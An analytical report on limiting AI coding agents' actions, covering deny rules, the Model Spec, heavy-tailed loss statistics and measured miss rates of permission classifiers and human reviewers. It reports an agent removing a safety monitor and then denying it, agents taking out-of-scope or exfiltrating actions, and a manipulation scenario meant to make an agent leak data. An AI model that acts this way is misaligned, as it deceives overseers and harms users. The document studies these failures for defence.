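Claude Code's list is the closest to a review rule. In its auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges whether to allow or block an action) checks the agent's commands, so that a person does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's documentation sets out four tiers of rules:

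1. Hard deny rules block an action whatever the user wants.
2. Soft deny rules block destructive actions that a user may have good reason to request.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft blocks.
4. A user's explicit request lifts any remaining soft block, if it describes the exact action.

In Claude Code's auto mode, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The only built-in hard deny rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same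 in most Claude apps.

These hard deny rules can still be changed. Users can add entries but cannot remove those their firm has set centrally, and anyone who writes a new hard deny list without including the defaults discards the built-in exfiltration rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells firms to use a separate deny list in their central settings, which the software checks before the classifier sees the action. That list matches the text of commands, while the classifier interprets rules written in ordinary English. Text matching leaves less room for interpretation, but it more easily misses variants of a command. For example, a pattern for "git push" does not catch the same command with an option inserted between the two words.

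Claude's constraints work through training. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude that mostly gives reasons and values, because the company wants models to use judgement in new situations. It keeps hard constraints for a few "especially high-stakes behaviors in which Claude should never engage", such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic describes the list of constraints as current and the constitution as a living document, and says some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

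OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. The levels in the October 2025 version are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nothing in a conversation can override a root rule (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules are mostly prohibitions, and if two conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI also commits, in separate "red-line principles", never to let its models facilitate harms such as terrorism, mass surveillance or the creation of biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company placed the root level above the system level in September 2025. Rules at the two levels had previously had the same authority.

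OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the red lines unchanged. But OpenAI had edited the spec to move one principle, on controlling and communicating side effects, from root level, where no user could override it, to user level, where a user can do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports that Claude Opus judged that it made no practical difference.

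Training a model to follow a ban also doesn't guarantee that it will. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A gate outside the model can block a command even if training has failed.

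Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to companies and public bodies. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation likely to cause significant harm, and building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Some have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public to search for a kidnapping victim, for example, if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves, so an approval within the system can lift that ban. Violations carry a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company willing to risk the fine could still break the ban, whereas a gate would stop the action.

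The Global Call has no legal force. More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest some red lines, including limits on human uses of AI, such as putting it in command of nuclear weapons, and on AI behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission, but they leave the final list to governments.

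The built-in bans on AI models do not cover ordinary database deletion. Claude Code's built-in rules treat force-pushes and production deployments as soft blocks, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidance under which a model weighs an action's irreversibility against goals such as finishing quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve outright bans for a much narrower class of actions.

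### Why decide before the case arises?

A fixed rule makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere, so two similar requests could lead to different judgements. With an explicit rule, a firm can plan around what the agent will refuse.

A ban is also easier to test than an expected-loss rule. A tester can check a ban on uploading customer records by seeing whether any records left the firm, but needs good estimates of p and L for every case to check whether an agent applies expected loss correctly. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios intended to cover as much of the Spec as possible. However, passing easy scenarios is weak evidence that an agent follows the rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult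 cases.

Publishing the rules also makes it harder to relax them quietly. A team can let an action through by lowering its estimate of p from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, without changing any policy. OpenAI had to edit a public document to demote its rule on side effects, so Mowshowitz could find the change in the changelog and object.

Bans are most useful against people who try to talk an agent into causing harm. Suppose an agent will send out a customer database if given a good enough reason, and each manipulative message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. An attacker who can send 5,000 different messages has a better than 99% chance of getting the data. The 2025 Model Spec addresses this by telling the model not to let a user's message change how it interprets higher-level rules, even if the message contains a moral appeal. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version also tells the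 model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An attacker can still try to persuade the agent that the ban does not apply, or look for a harmful action that isn't banned.

A ban also protects against honest mistakes in estimating p and L. A ban on deleting storage volumes would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent guessed about which environment it would affect. OpenAI's new Spec guards against a similar mistake with a root rule that Mowshowitz quotes. Under this rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

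A list of forbidden actions protects best against errors in estimating harm when it specifies the actions themselves rather than their effects. Software can check whether a command deletes a volume without knowing what the volume contains. Checking whether an answer gives "significant" help to a bioweapons attack is much harder because it requires an estimate of the answer's effect, and an error in that estimate becomes an error about whether the ban applies.

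### When a fixed limit beats a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should charge companies for pollution or fix the amount they may emit. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way. The choice matters when the regulator does not know how much it would cost companies to pollute less.

An expected-loss rule lets an agent act whenever the benefit is greater than p × L, the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, so it works like a charge of that amount on each risky action. A cap instead limits how many risky actions the agent may take, and a ban is a cap of zero.

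Suppose agents from several teams run large jobs on a shared database. On an average day, the 100th job is worth $100 to the team that runs it, and each further job is worth $1 less than the one before. The 100th job also does $100 of expected damage by making the database less reliable. The operator can either charge $100 for each job or allow only 100 jobs a day. Every job is worth $10 more on busy days and $10 less on quiet days, but the operator cannot tell in advance which it will be.

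With the charge, teams run 110 jobs on a busy day. Whether the extra ten are worth running depends on how fast the damage rises:

| Rise in damage with each further job | Value of the ten extra jobs | Damage they do | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1,050 | $1,025 | Charge, by $25 |
| $5 | $1,050 | $1,250 | Cap, by $200 |

On a quiet day, teams that face the charge run only 90 jobs, and the differences are the same. If damage rises slowly, they are right to cut back, because the jobs are worth less. If damage rises quickly, the last ten jobs they gave up were worth running, because they would have done so little harm.

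Weitzman's general formula for the average advantage of a charge over a cap is, in these terms,

σ² × (v − d) / (2v²)

where v is how fast the value of further jobs falls, d is how fast their damage rises, and σ² is the variance of the shift in value between days. Here v is 1 and σ² is 100. The cap is better whenever d is greater than v, and its advantage grows as the damage curve gets steeper.

In the steepest case, harm jumps at a single step. If a firm has three copies of its data, deleting the first may do almost no harm, while deleting the third destroys the data. A penalty low enough to permit useful deletions could also permit the last one if a team had an unusually strong reason to save space. Chen's reserve budgets showed a similar danger, since a small increase let agents delete database tables that the gate had previously protected. The firm could instead let agents delete two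 copies and forbid them to delete the third.

Uncertainty about L is not enough to justify a ban under Weitzman's argument. In his model, uncertainty about the damage affects the charge and the cap equally, unless the damage tends to be worst when teams most want to act, in which case the cap does better. The cap should be zero only if even the first action would do more harm than good, as deleting the only remaining copy usually would. A charge that rose with each job to match the damage would do better than either a fixed charge or a cap. But the operator would need to know the current load and estimate the damage correctly each time, and people lack such estimates for rare disasters.

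### The exceptions that a ban blocks

Every ban will sometimes block the right action. Suppose a firm's storage system starts to fail at night, and its agent could save the only copy of the customer records by uploading them to an outside server. A hard deny rule against exfiltration blocks the upload, and the firm loses the records unless someone wakes up in time to run the upload command themselves. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that bright-line rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

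Defenders accept this drawback because an agent may not be able to tell a real exception from a mistake. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Like the storage emergency, this case began with a technical failure and a plausible reason to send data somewhere else.

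Let g be the share of apparent emergencies that are real, B the benefit of acting in a real one, and L the loss from acting in a false one. Letting the agent make exceptions is worthwhile only if

g × B > (1 − g) × L

If 1 apparent emergency in 1,000 is real, B must be more than 999 times as large as L. If half are real, B only has to be larger than L. Bans therefore suit actions for which good reasons are rare and easy to fake, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They suit deleting files much less, because people ask agents to do that every day for ordinary reasons.

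A defender of expected loss can accept this argument. The disagreement is over whether the agent should repeat the calculation when someone presents it with an apparent emergency. If the ban exists because the agent misjudges such cases, letting it decide when to ignore the ban relies on the same faulty judgment.

Instead of banning an action outright, a firm could ask a person to decide when a real emergency justifies it. That works only if the person looks carefully, but in Anthropic's experiment paid testers stopped fewer than 14% of clearly dangerous commands. Those testers were approving routine prompts in the middle of other work, so the result may not apply to an engineer woken at night for one unusual decision. If such an engineer is available, requiring approval may be better than a ban.

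Banning only the agent from an action also costs less than banning everyone from it, because a person can still make the permissions change by hand, which cost $200 in the earlier example. If the firm needs ten such changes a year, the ban costs it $2,000, plus any harm from the delay. The ban reduces the risk only if the person is less likely than the agent to make the disastrous mistake.

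## Are agent losses so heavy-tailed that their average means little?

A firm can ban an action without knowing what an average accident would cost, but it needs that average to put a price on the action. For some kinds of loss, no finite average exists. Collecting more records doesn't help in such cases, because the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as the firm adds more.

### How an average becomes infinite

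Under the Pareto distribution used earlier for CVaR, the simplest power law, losses ten times larger are always 10^a times rarer, where a is the tail index. They are 100 times rarer when a is 2 but only about five times rarer when a is 0.7.

Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000. What each range of sizes adds to the average depends on how large its losses are and how often they happen:

| Size of loss | Added at index 2 | Added at index 1 | Added at index 0.7 |
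|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $1,800 | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $180 | $2,300 | $4,600 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | $18 | $2,300 | $9,200 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $1.80 | $2,300 | $18,400 |

At an index of 2, each range adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total approaches $2,000. At an index of 1, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, so every range adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. At 0.7, each range adds twice as much as the one before. The average and CVaR are therefore both infinite whenever the index is 1 or below.

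Most individual losses look ordinary. At an index of 0.7, half of them are below $2,700. But the largest of 100 losses has an even chance of exceeding $1.2 million, and the largest of 10,000 an even chance of exceeding about $870 million. As with the river floods, one such loss can outweigh all the others.

Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with an infinite average loss often fit records of catastrophic losses better than the alternatives do, even though the amount of money in the world is finite. They add that a firm can't rule out an infinite average by calculating the average of its own recorded losses, because any finite set of records has a finite average, whatever process produced it.

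### The effect of a cap

An obvious remedy is to choose a largest possible loss, C, and count anything above it as C. If m is the smallest loss, the average becomes

m + m × [(C/m)^(1−a) − 1] / (1 − a)

for any index other than 1. With a smallest loss of $1,000 and an index of 0.7, a cap of $1 billion gives an average of about $208,000. A cap of $1 trillion gives about $1.67 million.

The choice of cap can decide whether a person reviews an action. If an action has a 1-in-500,000 chance of causing such a loss, its expected loss is 42 cents with the lower cap and $3.34 with the higher one. If a review costs $2, the action runs without review under the lower cap and waits for a person under the higher one. The firm probably couldn't tell from its records which cap is right, because only about 1 loss in 16,000 reaches $1 billion. A firm with 10,000 past losses has a roughly even chance of never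 having had one that large.

The cap matters much less at higher indices:

| Tail index | Average with a $1 million cap | With a $1 billion cap | With a $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $24,000 | $208,000 | $1.67 million |
| 1 | $7,900 | $14,800 | $21,700 |
| 1.5 | $2,940 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

With a tail index of exactly 1, the average loss is infinite unless losses are capped, but raising the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion increases the capped average by less than half. Most guesses about p are off by more than that. The choice of cap becomes a serious problem when the index is further below 1.

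### Tail indices of related losses

Banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, staff errors, fraud and broken systems, are probably the closest well-studied analogue to agent mistakes. Chen and Wang cite a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli of losses that the Basel Committee had collected. Across eight lines of business, the estimated tail index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin.

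Agents with access to customer data can also leak it. Maillart and Sornette (2018), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost people's identity records. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 records, they estimated a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The estimate barely changed over the period, even though the number of incidents rose steeply. Businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions all had similar tails. With an index this low, ten times as many incidents would expose about 25 times as many records.

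An organisation cannot lose more records than it holds, and Maillart and Sornette found that the worst breaches were larger at larger organisations. Once someone had broken in, taking many records seemed hardly more difficult than taking a few. Much of the heavy tail therefore came from the enormous size of a few organisations. A small firm's losses could have a much lower limit than the overall index suggests.

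The number of records lost is only a rough guide to the money lost. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, got even lower figures from a commercial database of cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020. They used the Hill estimator, which calculates the index from how far the largest losses exceed a high threshold, and the typical estimate was below 0.5 for most types of incident and most industries. Malicious data breaches cost $25 million on average, though half cost less than about $530,000. However, fewer than 3% of the database's 132,126 incidents had both a recorded loss and the company details the researchers needed. If expensive incidents were more likely to have a published cost, the sample would misrepresent how common large losses are.

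*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies incidents that hit several organisations at once, which is the main fear about a change to a shared system. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and it identified more than 150 such incidents, covering over 5,000 claims. Because the claims did not show total economic losses, the researchers used the number of victims instead, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

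The best-fitting power law had a tail index of 0.74, which implies an infinite average. Henderson and colleagues generated artificial datasets from that power law and checked how well it fitted each one. About half fitted worse than the real data did, so a power law is plausible. But a lognormal distribution and a power law whose tail eventually drops away, both of which have finite averages, fitted slightly but not significantly better. Data on 150 incidents cannot settle whether the average is finite.

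They then used the power law to predict larger incidents than any in the data. Their starting point was the attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest incident by number of victims, for which they assumed a loss of $2 billion. The last column below divides each loss by the predicted time between incidents:

| Size of incident | Loss | Average years between incidents | Loss per year |
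|---|---|---|---|
| Same as MOVEit | $2 billion | 4 | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times larger | $20 billion | 28 | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times larger | $200 billion | 206 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 times larger | $2 trillion | 906 | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues conclude that insurers could bear a $200 billion loss every two centuries, since natural disasters of that size are more frequent. That seems fair for a single event, but the expected yearly cost keeps growing with the size of the incident, so the total depends on the largest incident included. The predictions are also very uncertain. The estimate of 206 years between such losses has a standard deviation of 621 years. Actual losses may be smaller than predicted, because people react to a disaster while it is happening. During the NotPetya attack, for example, companies that had heard about it switched off their computers before it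 could reach them.

Some related losses have thinner tails. Chen and Wang report that the standard Swiss test of insurers' solvency assumes a tail index between 1 and 2 for most kinds of large damage claim, and that estimates of the index for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5. Returns on financial assets typically have finite averages.

Agents can leak records, make bad payments and break shared systems, so a tail index below 1 is a reasonable working assumption for an agent with wide access, though it is borrowed from other risks. Losses from an agent that can only issue small refunds may have almost no tail.

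### What is known about agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, finds signs that the tail is getting heavier. It estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Over a similar period, the largest losses seemed to rise. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, blaming false statements by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Wrongful-death lawsuits have followed.

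These cases are weak evidence about the tail. They mostly involve chatbots and search results rather than agents using tools, and a lawsuit's claim is not a measured loss. The largest loss also tends to grow as the number of incidents rises, even if the tail stays the same. If incidents quadruple, the largest loss typically becomes about seven times larger at a tail index of 0.7 and twice as large at an index of 2.

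Trout and colleagues make a stronger argument from market structure. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. However, they write only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the extreme risks.

The largest collection of agent incidents can't settle the question either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, drawn from incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, with duplicates merged. Only 184 involved actual harm, and most of the others described security flaws or demonstrations by researchers.

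The registry's figures depend heavily on which websites supply its records. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 24% involved harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises this to 40%. Neither percentage measures the risk of using an agent, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Each event also counts once, whether it affected one customer or a million.

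The main obstacle to estimating the tail index is the lack of data on financial losses. Kumar and colleagues found too few sources that reported these losses, or that made clear whether the damage could be reversed, to analyse either. Even with complete figures, the estimate would rest on few incidents. Chen and Wang suggest basing the Hill estimator of the tail index on roughly the largest 1% to 5% of losses, which for 184 harmful incidents means at most nine.

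### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even if losses do not follow a power law, a firm's uncertainty about them can have the same effect. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a version of this that he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. His argument goes as follows:

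1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, Weitzman values an extra unit at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to a society living on 1% of today's consumption.
2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide the curve is. Extreme poverty is then so improbable that the average value of an extra unit is finite.
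3. In practice, people must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and they can never rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over every possible width gives a distribution whose tail is a power law.
4. Far enough into that tail, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The average is infinite, so people should apparently give up almost everything they have.

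A calculation shows why the last step works. Suppose the tail of the distribution in step 3 falls with the tenth power of distance from the centre, which is quite steep. When consumption drops from 1% to 0.1% of today's level, an extra unit becomes 100 times more valuable, but the probability density falls only by a factor of 58. With the next tenfold drop, the value again rises 100 times, and the density falls by a factor of 18.

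Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. He bases the floor on the value a society places on its survival, inferred from what it would pay to reduce its risk of extinction, much as economists infer the value of a life from what people pay for safety. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The theorem shows that as this value rises without limit, so does the amount people should sacrifice today, however many observations they have.

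A firm could make the same mistake with its agents by fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of past losses, treating the width of the curve as known, and concluding that a disaster is practically impossible. The one exception Weitzman allows is that the tail matters much less if people have good reason to believe that total damage is limited, for instance because a risk affects only a small part of what they own.

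### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can dominate a decision but thinks the theorem rests on special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he first objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. This assumption implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, as defenders of expected loss treat ruin.

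His other objection is that a fat tail is not enough. In a simplified version of the model, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. Expected utility is then finite as long as

k + 2 > η

It is finite despite the fat tail when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. The result therefore depends on how the tail compares with people's aversion to risk, and Weitzman derives the tail from particular assumptions about how people learn.

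Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For economic disasters, he estimated a tail index of about 4.2, which means the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate dropped to about 2.4, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. This is decent evidence about national economies but weaker evidence about a catastrophe that strikes everywhere at once, because a country in crisis can usually trade with others or receive aid.

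Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. An enormous expected loss from asteroids is no reason to spend money if nothing could stop the worst ones. Likewise, the size of a disaster is no reason to ask for a review that could not prevent it, though it may be a reason to refuse the change.

He suggests a practical test, using the example of a rule on how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault. Planners could work out the safe distance for earthquakes that happen once a century, then once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the distance settles at, say, 150 metres, the tail matters but the calculation works. If it goes from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres and keeps rising, no best distance exists. A firm can test a review rule the same way, by raising the cap on L tenfold several times and checking whether the decision stops changing.

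### When a limit on losses is informative

Nordhaus is right that real losses have limits, so an infinite average is a product of the model. Weitzman replies that a finite average would still be large and would depend on a limit nobody understands. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) takes a middle position. It recommends that government agencies calculate expected costs and benefits even for extreme risks, but treat the results as rough and also justify the policy in words.

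Who is right depends on where the limit comes from. Suppose an agent pays refunds from an account that never holds more than $50,000. With a tail index of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1,000, the average loss is about $8,400. Doubling the limit raises that average by only about 30%, and the firm knows the limit because it chose it. A firm can therefore make expected loss usable by restricting what an agent can reach, which may be easier than estimating a tail index.

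For the permissions change, the limit would be the total that all the connected firms and their customers could lose. Nobody has worked out that total, and all the money in the world is a valid cap but too high to be useful. The $208,000 and $1.67 million averages were both calculated using finite caps.

Bankruptcy also limits losses, but only those of the firm itself. If the firm has $10 million, its average loss in the 0.7 example is about $50,000. The average total loss to everyone affected, capped at $1 billion, is $208,000. A firm that used its own bankruptcy as the cap would therefore ignore about three-quarters of the expected harm, which other people would bear. An insurance policy with a maximum payout has a similar effect. The insurer can calculate its own average loss, but the customer or the public bears losses above the maximum.

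### Pascal's mugging

So far, the probabilities of large losses have followed a pattern. Expected loss is harder to apply when someone can simply name a vast loss. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger promises more. If Pascal thinks there is even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's contents makes handing it over a good bet. For any probability above zero, some finite promise is large enough to make it a good bet.

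An attacker could try to manipulate an agent that minimises expected loss by warning it of an enormous loss. Suppose leaking a customer database would cost $5 million, and the attacker claims that the power grid will collapse, costing $10 trillion, unless the agent sends the database to a certain address. By that rule, the agent should comply if it thinks there is more than a 1-in-2-million chance that doing so would prevent the collapse. If it thinks the chance is lower, the attacker can name a larger loss.

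One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but Phillips-Robins objects with a series of trades much like Stefánsson's ladder of outcomes. Each trade makes a benefit slightly less likely but vastly larger. If every such trade is an improvement, a long enough series ends with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who rejects that final option has to say which trade was not an improvement.

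Phillips-Robins prefers to give larger claims less credence. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. If doubling the claimed loss more than halves its probability, a bigger threat has a smaller expected loss and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. If the probability follows a power law, this requires a tail index above 1.

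But the data on breaches suggest that some real losses have an index of about 0.7, where doubling the loss reduces the probability by only about 38%. A firm that applied the mugger's discount to every large figure would badly underestimate those losses. The discount should depend on how someone arrived at the figure. An attacker can easily add zeros to a threat, so a larger number is no evidence of a larger danger. An engineer who traces which firms' systems a permissions change would expose, and what data each one holds, may reach an equally alarming total, but the firm can check it.

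## Can rare agent failures be measured well enough?

An engineer can roughly estimate the loss, L, by tracing which systems a permissions change would reach. The probability of failure, p, is harder to estimate because a firm's records usually contain no examples of a failure this rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has made 10,000 permissions changes without a disaster. If each change had a chance p of causing one, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so a higher p would make the record an unlikely piece of luck. In general, after n trials without a failure,

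upper 95% limit on p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and says it holds for n above 30.

Showing that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. To justify skipping a $2 review of a change that could cost $50 million, the firm must show that p is below 1 in 25 million, which takes about 75 million such trials. At 10,000 changes a year, the firm would need 7,500 years to run that many.

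The trials also have to resemble future use, and somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The theft of a database may go unnoticed for months, so some of the firm's 10,000 apparently clean changes may have caused harm that nobody has detected yet.

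Using 3/n as p is cautious, but it would send the firm's reviewers to whatever it had tested least. With 10,000 clean changes, the permissions change gets a p of 0.03% and an expected loss of $15,000, while a harmless new tool that has run 100 times gets a p of 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative limits can backfire in decision calculations, and recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything known about the risk. That works well when there is relevant experience, but for the permissions change the starting distribution would be mostly opinion.

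### Aviation's one in a billion

Civil aviation has faced this problem for decades. Its best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

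In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing needed by enough, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To be much more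 confident than that, the person must have already believed the program was reliable before the test began.

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the target or give up on proving by experiment that they have met it, and that "neither option is very appealing". The aviation target excluded software faults. For those, regulators asked developers to follow prescribed practices, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that following them was not enough evidence of such low failure rates.

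Agents are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that seldom acts and can be run much faster in tests than in real use. If a simulated permissions change takes a minute, 1,000 copies of an agent could complete 75 million trials in 52 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

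That doubt is serious for agents. An agent could have passed millions of tests in a simulation that did not reproduce the shared volume name behind the PocketOS deletion. Evidence from one version of the model is also weaker when applied to the next, because even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

### How often does an automatic check miss?

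If something checks an agent's actions, a firm needs p for the agent and the check together, which is the chance that the agent proposes a disastrous action multiplied by the chance that the check lets it through. The second probability is much easier to measure.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, tested the classifier that approves or blocks the coding agent's commands. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

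With a sample of 52 dangerous actions, the 95% range for the true miss rate is about 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to between 15% and 19% would take roughly 1,350 dangerous actions, and Anthropic has to wait for its agent to attempt them. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

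Even so, this range matters less than how often the agent proposes a disaster, which cannot be estimated from a collection of 52 bad actions. Suppose the agent proposes a disastrous $50 million change once in 10 million actions, and the classifier misses such changes as often as it missed the 52. The remaining expected loss is between about 50 cents and $1.50 per action, so even a perfect $2 review is not worthwhile. If the agent instead proposes such a change once in a million actions, the remaining loss is between $5 and $15, and the same review is worthwhile across the whole range.

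The miss rate also depends on what counts as a bad action. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without saying exactly which. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload.

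In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%, and the checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%. When the researchers tested Claude Code's checker on the same 24 actions twice more, it approved 10 and then 16. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, such as a rule that it could delete only that user's own files. Once the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of those recorded actions.

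The agents also behaved better. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 128.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

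The testers got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this kind of decline.

Using both checks helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their overall detection rate, they would have caught about 16. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that backup systems fail independently. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. A dangerous command that looks routine to a classifier may also look routine to a tired person. A firm that multiplies the two miss rates will therefore overestimate its protection.

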